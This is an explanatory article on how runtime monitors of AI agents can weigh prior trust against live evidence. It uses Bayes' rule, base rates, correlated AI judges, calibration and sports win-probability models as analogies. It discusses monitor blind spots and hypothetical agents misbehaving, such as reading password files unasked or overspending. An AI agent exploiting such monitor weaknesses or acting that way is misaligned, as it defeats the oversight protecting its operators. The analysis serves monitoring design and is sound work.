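# Weighing prior trust scores against live evidence when monitoring AI agents

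## Prior trust, live evidence and how the two combine

An AI agent here means a system that carries out a task over many steps, running commands, calling software tools and sending messages with little human direction. A runtime monitor is a program, often an AI model, that watches an agent while it works and can raise an alarm or stop it. An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task.

A monitor can usually assign an agent a prior trust score before an episode begins. The score is an estimate of how likely the agent is to behave well, and it may draw on the agent's reputation, results from safety evaluations or a log of past runs. Once the episode starts, the monitor also receives live evidence, such as the agent's actions, tool calls and written reasoning. Sometimes the two conflict. Suppose an agent with a thousand clean runs opens a file of passwords that its task does not require.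 The monitor then has to decide how much the clean record should reduce its suspicion of that act.

### What a monitor knows and what it observes

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, treats reputation as a verifiable history of past actions that helps predict an agent's reliability, which can't be observed directly. In this framework, an agent with a high reputation works with minimal intervention, while a low-trust agent faces spending caps and mandatory oversight. Prior trust therefore affects both the monitor's belief about the agent and how much live evidence the monitor collects, so an undeserved good reputation can reduce the evidence that would correct it.

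*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that adds each new event to the record of the episode so far and checks the whole record against a list of safety properties. If the record violates one, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls back its work or escalates the case. What a monitor can observe depends on its access. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish black-box monitoring, which covers only inputs, outputs and their direct consequences, from white-box monitoring, which also covers the agent's internal states and decision logic. They caution that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match its internal state, so a monitor cannot assume that a reassuring explanation is accurate.

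A monitor that has both a prior and live evidence can err in two directions. Over-updating means moving a belief further than the evidence warrants, such as deciding that a reliable agent is a saboteur after one odd command. Under-updating means moving it less than the evidence warrants, often because the prior is too firm, such as assuming that an agent had an innocent reason to access a password file because it has always behaved well. Both errors were known in computer security long before AI agents existed. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes systems that look for hackers among a large number of ordinary users. An operator who forgets how rare hackers are will act on every signal, including many false alarms, while one who ignores the signals gets no benefit from the system.

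Live evidence should sometimes override prior trust entirely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has an exact rule for combining a prior belief with new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio. For a monitor, this is how many times more probable an observation is if the agent is misbehaving than if it is not. Bayes' rule then reads:

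posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Turing (2015) called this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper that became public only decades later, and illustrated it with invented figures. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Two in three men who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with one in four who die of other causes. For a man who died in bed, the likelihood ratio is therefore 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 2 to 3 that he died of heart failure, a probability of 40%.

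With many pieces of evidence the multiplications pile up, so code-breakers worked in logarithms, which turn products into sums:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Turing measured evidence in decibans, where ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. The death in bed adds 4.3 decibans in favour of heart failure. If the man's father also died of heart failure, that adds 3.8, and a ground-floor bedroom adds 10 (on Turing's made-up statistics), for a total of 18.1. The prior odds of 1 to 4 equal minus 6 decibans, so the final figure is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. Statisticians now call the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence, and *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) writes the rule in the same additive form.

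### Where the weights are

Bayes' rule needs no separate setting for how much the prior should count against the evidence, because the prior odds and the likelihood ratio already determine this. A detector that flags 90% of misbehaving episodes and 10% of good ones has a likelihood ratio of 9 when it raises a flag, so the flag multiplies the prior odds of misbehavior by 9. If it flags 60% of misbehaving episodes and 40% of good ones, the ratio is 1.5 and a flag changes the belief only slightly. If it flags both equally often, the ratio is 1 and a flag leaves the belief unchanged.

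The same holds for the prior. An operator who starts with no idea how often an agent misbehaves might treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 10 clean runs, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of misbehaviour in the next run at 1 in 12, about 8%. After 1,000 clean runs, the chance is about 0.1%. The longer record counts for more because it justifies more extreme odds. In Turing's units, a 0.1% prior is 30 decibans against misbehaviour, and a flag from the better detector above moves the odds 9.5 decibans the other way. The monitor would need more than three such independent flags to reach even odds.

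Some designs add an explicit weight. *Position* (2026) argues that systems coordinating several AI agents should keep their beliefs consistent with Bayes' rule, and it raises each agent's likelihood to a power that depends on that agent's reliability. With an exponent of one half, a likelihood ratio of 9 becomes 3. This is sensible when a source overstates the strength of its evidence and nobody has measured the true ratio. If the ratio is already correct, the exponent should be 1, so any adjustment should rest on evidence about the source, not on a general feeling that priors deserve more respect.

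### Base rates

If a monitor knows nothing about an agent, the natural prior is the base rate, which is how often misbehaviour occurs in the relevant population of episodes. People tend to ignore it. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the classic medical example of a test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, used for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 99, which raises the odds of illness from 1:9,999 to about 1:101, so the patient has about a 1% chance of being ill.

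Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, twenty of which come from two break-ins. If a detector caught all twenty and raised a false alarm on only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share of true alarms drops from about 67% to 58%. The drop is modest because the likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Going from 70% to perfect detection multiplies the ratio by only 1.4, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold multiplies it by ten, so for rare events nearly all the available improvement comes from reducing false alarms.

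The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 action sequences in which a monitor reads only the early, harmless-looking steps and must predict whether the agent will go on to do something unethical. *PreAct-Bench* uses a base rate of 8%, which is the share of malicious requests among real users' queries, because no good figure for agent misbehaviour was available. At that rate, only 44% of the flags from a detector that is right 90% of the time on both classes are correct. Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the unethical sequences, but just 35% of its flags would be correct at the 8% rate, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made no false accusations by the same measure, but it missed 31% of the unethical sequences. If the base rate were below 8%, an even smaller share of Gemma's flags would be correct.

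### Evidence with a shared cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the agent is misbehaving. Turing stated this condition for his own example: among men who died of heart failure, knowing that a man slept on the ground floor must not make it more likely that he died in bed. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives a general formula that still works when the condition fails. In this formula, the weight of two observations together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first.

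In the earlier example, an agent opens a password file. Suppose one monitor flags this from the command log, and another flags it because the agent's written reasoning mentions the same file. Suppose also that each flag alone has a likelihood ratio of 9. Counting both in full gives a combined ratio of 81, which raises a 5% prior to a posterior of 81%. But if the second monitor always flags the file when the first one does, its flag adds no information after the first, so its likelihood ratio at that point is 1. The combined ratio is then 9, and the correct posterior is 32%.

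Real AI judges are only partly independent of one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges (five small open models, each under two prompts) pick the better of two answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula for the effective number of judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. By this formula, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

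Better models still made correlated errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five weaker open models to a group of six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, although the three leading models from different companies still had the most accurate majority vote.

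*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how this affects unanimous verdicts. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. In odds, that is 10 to 1 instead of about 10,000 to 1. Neither study had its judges monitor agents, so the exact figures may not carry over, but similar models reading the same transcript could easily share a blind spot.

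Prior trust and live evidence can overlap. If a monitor reads an agent's reputation before rating the agent's behaviour, its rating may already reflect that reputation. Combining the rating with the prior by Bayes' rule would then count the reputation twice.

### Reading a suspicion score

AI monitors typically output a suspicion score, which estimates how likely misbehaviour is, and seldom a likelihood ratio. The monitor prompt in *PreAct-Bench* sets a scale from 0 (certain that nothing warrants suspicion) to 100 (certain that the agent has done something unacceptable), with 50 meaning "no idea". The prompt suggests reading the score as a probability.

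If complete ignorance corresponds to 50%, the scale starts from even odds, and the whole distance from 50 to the final score reflects what the monitor found in the transcript. Even odds suit the benchmark, which pairs each ethical sequence with an unethical one for the same task, but they poorly describe most agents at work. Users of the monitor can correct for this by treating the score as evidence and supplying the proper prior separately. A score of 90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and since the starting odds were 1 to 1, the likelihood ratio is 9.

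For an agent with a 0.1% prior, the odds go from 1 to 999 up to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. For an agent with a 5% prior they go from 1 to 19 up to 9 to 19, or about 32%. Other scores convert in the same way:

| Suspicion score | Likelihood ratio | Result with a 0.1% prior | Result with a 5% prior | Result with a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/9 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 50% |
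| 90 | 9 | 0.9% | 32% | 90% |
| 99 | 99 | 9% | 84% | 99% |

The conversion assumes that the monitor model follows the scale's instructions. A model may instead lower its scores because misbehaviour is rare, in which case adding a low prior counts the rarity twice. Scores from different prompts may also not be comparable. *Back to Basics* (2026) has a monitor prompt with nearly the same 0 to 100 scale, including the midpoint for no idea, but it reserves scores of 90 and above for cases with affirmative evidence of malicious intent, beyond the unauthorised effect itself. Under that rule, a clearly unauthorised act with no sign of intent must score below 90, however strong the evidence that it happened, so one monitor could give 89 and another 95 on the same facts.

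### From belief to action

A probability of 0.9% sounds like a reason to do nothing, but whether it is depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability of misbehaviour. Raising an alarm is a mistake if the agent is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent is a mistake if the agent is guilty, with an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when:

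odds of misbehaviour > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should act once the odds pass 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. The agent with the 0.1% prior and a score of 90 falls just short of that threshold and would cross it at a score of 91.

The agent with the 5% prior is above the alarm threshold before it has done anything. The monitor should leave it alone only if live evidence brings its suspicion score below about 16. The other agent's threshold is 91, and the difference comes entirely from the prior. If a false alarm is only a hundredth as bad as a miss, the alarm probably triggers something mild, such as a closer look by a second model or a request for human approval, so the lower threshold is less harsh than it may look. Wrongly shutting down a day's work does far more harm and needs correspondingly higher odds.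 A monitor with several possible responses therefore needs a different threshold for each.

The harm from an error also depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues would let a system reassign work automatically after a reversible failure, but would require immediate termination or human escalation after one that is irreversible and critical. False alarms also make later true alarms less useful, an effect that a simple ratio can leave out. Axelsson expected that a security officer who mostly receives false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

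Tomašev and colleagues define trust at one point as a degree of belief in an agent and at another as a threshold set by the person delegating the task. These are separate quantities that are often confused. High stakes are a good reason to act on a small probability of misbehavior, but not to report a larger one. If a monitor reports a higher probability because the task is sensitive, and its operator lowers the threshold for acting for the same reason, the stakes are counted twice.

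### Calibration and the Brier score

Combining prior trust with live evidence relies on calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match observed frequencies. For example, events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. A raw suspicion score can be very poorly calibrated. If a score of 90 has a true likelihood ratio of 9 and the agents' prior probability of misbehaviour is 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred episodes with that score will involve misbehaviour.

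A likelihood ratio can be calibrated too, and the check does not depend on the base rate. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* explains that each weight of evidence should occur under the two hypotheses in the proportion it implies. For a monitor, scores of 90 should occur nine times as often among misbehaving episodes as among well-behaved ones. An operator can test this on a balanced set of examples and still use the result where misbehaviour is rare, as long as the examples resemble the real episodes.

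A monitor that gives every episode the base rate is perfectly calibrated but detects nothing. The Brier score measures more than calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

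Brier scores are easy to misread when misbehaviour is rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, a monitor that assigns every episode a probability of 0.1% has a Brier score of about 0.001. A monitor that assigns 90% to the episode with misbehaviour and 10% to each of the others separates them perfectly, but its score is 0.01, ten times worse, because it overestimates the risk in the 999 episodes without misbehaviour. A Brier score therefore means little without the score of the base rate on the same episodes for comparison.

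The evidence on AI monitors' own probabilities is not encouraging. In *PreAct-Bench*, most models gave overconfident ratings bunched at the extremes, whereas human annotators spread theirs fairly evenly. The comparison used the Ranked Probability Score, a relative of the Brier score for ratings on an ordered scale. Letting the larger Qwen3 model reason at length before answering improved its score from 0.425 to 0.251 (lower is better), but made it worse at telling ethical from unethical sequences. These scores measure how far models differ from human annotators, who may be miscalibrated themselves. A proper test needs many forecasts whose outcomes are beyond dispute. Such forecasts are scarce for agent misbehaviour, which is rare and sometimes concealed, but professional sport has thousands, each made before a game that ends with a known winner.

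## American football: a pre-game forecast that fades with the clock

A National Football League (NFL) game lasts 60 minutes, split into four quarters. Before it starts, bookmakers publish a point spread, the winning margin that betting markets expect. Once play begins, the score supplies live evidence. A win-probability model combines the spread and the score into a running estimate of a team's chance of winning. Like a runtime monitor, the model takes a prior and a stream of observations as inputs.

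These models typically give the spread less influence as the game goes on. This supports having a monitor give prior trust less influence during an episode only if the spread fades for a reason that also applies to trust.

### From point spread to win probability

Pro Football Reference's *The P-F-R Win Probability Model* describes a simple and fully public method. It starts from the statistician Hal Stern's finding that final margins in three NFL seasons from the early 1980s followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the point spread, with a standard deviation of 13.86 points. The site recalculated the figure for 1978 to 2012 and uses 13.45. The spread is therefore right on average but a poor guide to any single game, since about a third of games end more than 13 points away from it.

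Wayne Winston's book *Mathletics* uses the bell curve to calculate a team's chance of winning. For a 7-point favourite, with Stern's original standard deviation of 13.86 points, 68.0% of the curve lies above half a point, which counts as a win. Another 2.5% lies between minus half a point and plus half a point, which counts as a tie after 60 minutes. Treating overtime as a coin toss adds half of that 2.5%, so the favourite's chance of winning is 69.3%.

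During the game, the site shrinks the spread in proportion to the time left, so a team that was a 3-point favourite at kick-off is expected to outscore its opponent by 2.25 points in the last 45 minutes. It shrinks the standard deviation in proportion to the square root of the time left, from 13.45 to 11.65 after one quarter. The square root comes from assuming that changes in the margin during different parts of the game are independent. Their variances then add, so half a game has half the variance of a whole one and about 71% of the standard deviation.

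The site also accounts for which team has the ball and where. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. For each situation, the site estimates the average net points from the next score. A first down on a team's own 20-yard line is worth 0.28 points. If the team then gains three yards, the value drops to 0.14, because three yards is less than it needed from that attempt. An observation that looks favourable can therefore be mildly bad news, and the only way to tell is to check a record of what usually follows.

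Pro Football Reference gives the example of a 3-point favourite that leads by 7 with ten minutes left. The spread is now worth only half a point, so the expected final margin is 7.5, and the standard deviation has fallen to about 5.5. The favourite's chance of winning is 91.3%. If the opponent has a first down 20 yards from the favourite's goal line, a position worth 4.24 points, the effective lead shrinks to 2.76 and the chance falls to 72.3%. Without the spread, the original 91.3% would only fall to about 90%. At this stage, field position can change the forecast more than ten times as much as the pre-game spread does.

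### Stern's formula

Apart from field position and the allowance for ties, the whole method fits in one line. Polson and Stern (2015), in *The implied volatility of a sports game*, set out the model that Stern first proposed for basketball. Let t be the share of the game already played, l the team's current lead, μ the point spread in its favour and σ the standard deviation for a full game. Then:

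win probability = Φ( (l + μ(1 − t)) / (σ√(1 − t)) )

The numerator is the expected final margin, which is the lead so far plus the advantage still to come. The denominator is the standard deviation of the points still to come. The function Φ converts the result, a number of standard deviations, into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%.

Splitting the fraction in two separates the live evidence from the prior:

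l / (σ√(1 − t)) + μ√(1 − t) / σ

The lead's term grows as time runs out, because it is divided by a shrinking number. The spread's term shrinks towards zero. At any moment, one point of spread counts for (1 − t) times as much as one point of lead, so at half-time it takes two points of spread to offset one point on the scoreboard. With σ at 13.45, the formula gives these values:

| Time left | Spread still to come for a 3-point favourite | Standard deviation of remaining margin | Win probability, 3-point favourite with scores level | Win probability, even teams, 7-point lead |
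|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 3.00 | 13.45 | 59% | 70% |
| 45 minutes | 2.25 | 11.65 | 58% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 1.50 | 9.51 | 56% | 77% |
| 15 minutes | 0.75 | 6.73 | 54% | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 0.25 | 3.88 | 53% | 96% |

Polson and Stern applied the formula to the 2013 Super Bowl, in which the Baltimore Ravens started as 4-point underdogs, led by 15 at half-time and won by 3. The pre-game odds implied a σ of 10.6, which is low for the NFL. With that value, the formula gave the Ravens a 96% chance at half-time, while prices on a betting exchange implied 90%.

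Polson and Stern attribute the gap to bettors expecting a more volatile second half, equivalent to a σ of 14. The usual σ of 13.45 would have given 91%. Bettors could instead have changed their minds about the teams, but to reach 90% with σ at 10.6, they would have had to rate the Ravens almost 11 points worse than their opponents after watching them build a 15-point lead. The 90% figure alone cannot show which explanation is right, because it depends on both the teams' strength and the amount of luck still to come.

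The formula is about as accurate as a random forest, a more elaborate machine-learning method that averages the output of many decision trees. Ruscio and Brady (2021), in *Estimating Win Probability for NFL Games*, tested the Pro Football Reference version on about 670,000 plays from 4,240 games. Its Brier score was 0.15185, against 0.15188 for a random forest. The difference is far too small to be meaningful, especially because all the plays in a game share one result. Using a simulated version of football, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, found that this sharing made a dataset of 4,101 games only 56% as large in effect as it appeared.

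The formula did worse than the random forest in the second half. Ruscio and Brady improved it by never letting the time remaining fall below 450 seconds in the calculation, which suggests that the original formula's forecasts moved toward 0% or 100% too quickly. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026) likewise finds that the calibration errors of published NFL forecasts occur almost entirely in the last fifth of the game and at probabilities near 0% and 100%.

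In 2016, Pro Football Reference switched to a separate model for the last five minutes of a game. With ten seconds left, a team that trails by 2 and has the ball 20 yards from the end zone will try a field goal, worth 3 points. Its chance of winning is close to the chance that the kick succeeds, so the average of 4.24 points for that position is irrelevant.

### A spread that decays faster

nflfastR, a free software package widely used to analyse NFL games, handles the spread differently. The source code in nflfastR's *Compute expected points* multiplies it by e^(−4t), where t is again the share of the game played. That leaves 37% of the spread after one quarter, 14% at half-time and 5% after three quarters. The corresponding figures in Stern's model are 75%, 50% and 25%. The code also divides the lead by the same factor, so a 7-point lead at half-time enters the model as about 52.

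The decayed spread is one of twelve inputs to a set of decision trees, so the 14% is not the weight of the pre-game forecast at half-time. Each tree splits plays at thresholds and assigns a small adjustment, and the model adds these up. Suppose one tree splits at a decayed spread of 0.5. At kick-off, a team is above that threshold if it was favoured by more than half a point, but by half-time it must have been favoured by more than 3.7 points. The effect on the win probability depends on the adjustments on either side of the split, which come from the training data. The trees also receive the time left and the unscaled lead, so they can strengthen or weaken the effect of the spread at different stages of the game.

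Baldwin (2021) reports in *nflfastR EP, WP, CP xYAC, and xPass models* that adding the spread reduced the share of plays on which the model picked the wrong winner from 27% to 23%. These figures come from cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of its training. Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, fell from 0.52 to 0.44, which is like raising the typical probability given to the eventual winner from 59% to 64%. Discarding the pre-game forecast once the game is under way would therefore make predictions less accurate, even though the forecast's influence fades.

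Adding the spread did not improve calibration. The average gap between predicted and observed win rates was small either way, at 0.55 percentage points without the spread and 0.66 with it. The spread was worth including because it made the forecasts better at separating winners from losers.

Baldwin also tried the spread without any decay, and calibration got worse, most of all in the fourth quarter. This is a little surprising, because the trees had the clock as an input and hundreds of thousands of plays to learn from, so they could in principle have learned to ignore the spread late in the game. One possible reason is that neither a game's spread nor its result changes from play to play, so the trees can learn chance links between particular spreads and particular results. Decay reduces this risk late in the game by bringing all the spreads close to zero.

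The pre-game forecast also loses influence when the weights are estimated from data. In *iWinRNFL*, Pelechrinis (2017) fitted a simpler model to seven NFL seasons and found that the effect of the gap in team ratings fell as the game went on, while the effect of the lead rose. For college football, *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability* (2022) shifts weight from the pre-game forecast to the live estimate as the game nears its end or one team pulls far ahead.

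### Why the spread fades

In Stern's formula, μ is a constant, so the estimate of how good the teams are never changes during the game. The spread's influence still falls to zero by the end, because strength can affect only the points still to be scored. A team that is 3 points better over 60 minutes is expected to outscore its opponent by only half a point in the last ten.

What happens to the belief about strength is a separate calculation. Ekström and Vaicenavicius (2015), in *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion*, analyse a quantity that moves randomly but also drifts at a steady, unknown rate, and ask what an observer should believe about the drift. In Stern's model the lead is such a quantity and the difference in strength is its drift. Suppose the belief before the game is a bell curve centred on the spread μ, with a standard deviation of s points. Rescaled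 to football, their result becomes:

revised strength = (1 − w) × μ + w × (l / t), where w = s²t / (σ² + s²t)

The term l / t is the final margin if the game continues at its current rate, and w is the weight on the live evidence.

A 3-point favourite that is 14 points behind at half-time is on course to lose by 28. For illustration, suppose s is 4, so the favourite's true advantage could easily be 7 points or slightly negative. Half a game then has a weight of 8 / (180.9 + 8), or about 4%. The revised strength is 96% of 3 plus 4% of −28, or about 1.7 points.

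| | Before the game | At half-time, 14 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 59% | 9% |
| Estimated strength | 3 points better | 1.7 points better |
| Chance of being the stronger team | 77% | 67% |

The win probabilities come from Stern's formula. Allowing for uncertainty about strength changes each by less than a percentage point. The 13.45 already includes some error in the spread, and removing that error would lower the revised strength only slightly, to about 1.6.

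The favourite will almost certainly lose the game, but it is still probably the better team. Luck explains most of the margin in a half of football, so one half is weak evidence of a team's strength. Even if the favourite loses by 14, it should be favoured by about 1.6 points in a rematch the next day. With these figures, a prior on strength would still have half the weight in the estimate after 11 full games.

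Analysts do let beliefs about team strength fade, but over a much longer period. Before each season, Pelechrinis rates the teams using betting on how many games each will win, then reduces the rating's weight by a tenth of its original value every week, so that it reaches zero after ten weeks. That speed makes sense if pre-season ratings are less certain than a spread published just before a game. The rating fades because each week's results provide new evidence about strength, whereas a spread would lose influence during a game even if the play revealed nothing new about the teams.

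### When the belief should move within a game

Stern's model may be too rigid in assuming that strength never changes. A star player can get hurt, or a team can simply have a bad day, and the score then carries news about the rest of the game. *A Bayesian In-Play Prediction Model for Association Football Outcomes* (2020) tests this for soccer. It points out that an ordinary in-play model improves during a match merely because less time remains, and it adds a step that revises each team's scoring rate:

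revised rate = prior rate × (r + goals scored) / (r + goals expected so far)

The larger r is, the more weight the model gives its prior. Suppose a team was expected to score 0.8 goals by half-time and has scored 3. Its estimated scoring rate rises by about 2% if r is 100, but more than doubles if r is 0.8.

When the researchers set r from the precision of the historical estimates, they got values of roughly 30 to 150. The rates then barely moved, and the forecasts did not improve. Fitting r to goals data gave about 3 for home teams and 5 for away teams, which the researchers still considered too high. They then set r to the number of goals expected by half-time, a choice based more on judgement than theory. This improved forecasts of who would win English Premier League matches and of the total goals scored, but not of the goal difference.

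The result is mixed, but it shows one way to misjudge a prior. Years of matches can give a very precise estimate of a team's average strength but a much less precise one of how it will play today. A prior based on that average can therefore be far too confident about a single match. The same problem arises for an agent with a thousand clean runs if its model, instructions or tools have since changed.

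Tennis gives clearer evidence that updating within a match helps. Kovalchik and Reid (2019), in *A calibration method with dynamic updates for within-match forecasting of wins*, revised their estimates of players' ability during matches. Compared with holding ability constant, this cut the error in predicting serve performance by 28% and improved the accuracy of predicted winners by four percentage points. A tennis match has many points, most of them informative about serving, so evidence about ability can build up faster than it does from a few touchdowns.

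### Which monitoring questions have a clock

Judging whether an agent is malicious or has been hijacked is like judging a team's strength rather than predicting the final score, so the passage of time alone doesn't change the answer. If an agent spends an hour on steps that a good agent and a bad one would carry out in the same way, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior should stay where it was.

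Applying nflfastR's decay to an agent's trust score would give badly wrong results. Suppose an agent's record puts the chance that it is malicious at 0.1%, and the monitor multiplies the logarithm of those odds by e^(−4t). With no informative evidence, the monitor's estimate would rise to 28% halfway through the run and 47% by the end. Shrinking the spread to zero works in football because a team has no further advantage to gain when no time is left, but shrinking log odds to zero means treating the agent as equally likely to be malicious or not. A distrusted agent could also improve its standing just by waiting.

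The answers to the two kinds of question should also respond differently to late evidence. When evenly matched teams are tied, one extra point raises a team's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points at the start, 4 at half-time and 7 with ten minutes left. With the same 4-point uncertainty as before, it raises the team's chance of being the stronger one by just under 0.9 percentage points throughout. Ekström and Vaicenavicius prove more generally that, for a given current belief about the direction of the drift, sensitivity to new evidence never rises with time, and that it stays constant if the drift can take only two values. A monitor that sorts agents into good and malicious has a two-valued prior. If a suspicious command is equally strong evidence at step 5 and at step 90, it should therefore change the same belief by the same amount at both steps.

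Some monitoring questions do resemble predicting a final score. Suppose an agent has a spending cap of $500 for a 100-step task, and similar runs have cost $4 a step. The forecast at the start is $400. If the agent has spent $450 after 80 steps, the forecast is $450 plus 20 times $4, or $530, and the monitor should expect it to exceed the cap. At the start, the whole forecast was based on the past record, but now only $80 of it is. The same reasoning applies to whether a task will finish before its deadline or an agent will use up a shared computing quota.

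The risk of future misbehaviour also depends on the time left. A hazard rate is the chance, at each step, that an agent which has behaved well so far starts to misbehave. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1%, an agent with 100 steps left has a 9.5% chance of starting to misbehave before the end. With ten steps left, the chance is 1%. The hazard rate is the same, so the agent is no more trustworthy than before, but it has fewer steps in which to start misbehaving.

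That decline applies only to misbehaviour that has not yet begun. If the agent may have copied a password file at step 20, getting closer to step 100 is no reason to suspect it less. A monitor that reports a single risk figure for the rest of the episode could let this suspicion fall as the remaining steps run out, so it needs to estimate what the agent has already done separately from what it might still do. The operator will need the estimate of past misbehaviour after the run ends, when the risk for the remaining steps is zero and the next decision is whether to give the agent another task.

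## Basketball: fitting the weight on the pre-game forecast

In Stern's football formula, the clock alone determines how fast the pre-game forecast fades. Another approach is to choose the weight that would have predicted past games best. *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for National Basketball Association* (Maddox, Sides and Harvill, 2022) does this for NBA games, which last 48 minutes. Its model estimates the home team's chances from the score and the clock, ignoring who is playing, and then averages the result with a pre-game forecast.

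A weighted average is also an obvious way to combine an agent's trust score with a monitor's suspicion score. It works only if the weights are right and averaging makes sense at all, and basketball offers a test of both conditions.

### A live estimate from similar games

The model estimates the home team's chances at a given moment from earlier games in which the home team had a similar lead at a similar time. "Similar" means within two points and three seconds. The range of leads is narrower in the last three minutes, when a single basket matters more. If the home team won n of N such games, the simplest estimate is n/N.

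That estimate is unreliable when N is small. In 2018, Drexel University beat Delaware after trailing by 34 points, the largest comeback in top-division college basketball history. *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for college basketball* (Maddox, Sides and Harvill, 2022), which presents an earlier model, reports that raw frequencies gave a home team in that position a nearly 100% chance of winning, because Drexel's game was the only one on record.

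Their remedy is to add imaginary games to the record, with α "pseudo-wins" and β "pseudo-losses":

live estimate = (n + α) / (N + α + β)

For the NBA model, Maddox and colleagues asked 14 experts, some of them from teams' front offices, how likely a team was to win in various game situations. The experts' average answer determines the ratio of pseudo-wins to pseudo-losses, and the more closely they agree, the more imaginary games the model adds. For a lead of 10 to 19 points late in the first quarter, their answers give 19 pseudo-wins and 7 pseudo-losses, which is a 73% chance of winning with the weight of 26 games. If the record held only two such games, both wins, the estimate would be 21/28, or 75%. With 800 wins in 1,000 games, the estimate would be 79.8%, because the experts' answers would barely shift the record's 80%.

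This method can overstate how much the experts know. For a lead of at least 15 points with one to three minutes left, the experts agreed so closely that the method gives their opinion the weight of 330 games. But the 14 experts follow the same league and share much of their experience, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as with the AI judges whose errors were correlated.

The imaginary games barely improved accuracy overall. In the 2018–19 college basketball season, they lowered the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) from 0.1453 to 0.1450, while adding a pre-game forecast for the two teams lowered it to 0.1284. With 30,789 past games to draw on, the model seldom needed prior assumptions about typical situations, but we can't tell from records of typical games whether a particular team is unusually good. Likewise, we can learn from the logs of thousands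 of agents how often a certain command precedes misbehaviour, but not whether this agent is more trustworthy than most.

### Choosing the weight

The final estimate is:

(1 − w) × pre-game probability + w × live estimate

The pre-game probability comes from team ratings published by the website TeamRankings.com, and w is the weight on the live estimate. Maddox and colleagues compared three formulas for w. One makes it proportional to the time played, another adds the size of the lead, and the most flexible one also includes the square of the lead and an adjustment for tied games. They tried nearly the same formulas in their 2022 model of college football. The Brier scores were:

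| What the weight depends on | NBA | College football |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.1622 | 0.1272 |
| Time and lead | 0.1613 | 0.1250 |
| Time, lead and lead squared | 0.1598 | 0.1265 |

In both sports, forecasts improved when the weight depended on the lead as well as the clock. The best football formula is:

w = 0.096 + 0.00018 × seconds played + 0.0252 × lead

The live estimate therefore has a weight of about 10% at tip-off and 42% in a game tied at half-time. If one team leads by 14 at half-time, the weight is 77%. Each point of lead has the same effect on the weight as 140 seconds of play. In a game that is still tied when time runs out, the pre-game forecast keeps a weight of about 26%, which is reasonable because the better team still has an advantage in overtime.

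The comparison between the formulas is weaker than it looks in the table, and a gap of 0.0015 between two formulas is weak evidence for the more complicated one. Maddox and colleagues chose the coefficients that minimised the Brier score on the same seasons they used to compare the formulas. Each longer formula contains the shorter ones as special cases, so it should score at least as well on those games even if the extra terms are useless. In football the longest formula scored worse than the one above it, so the fitting procedure missed the best coefficients. The NBA Brier scores also average over 6.6 million game-seconds from only about 2,300 games, and all the seconds in a game share one result.

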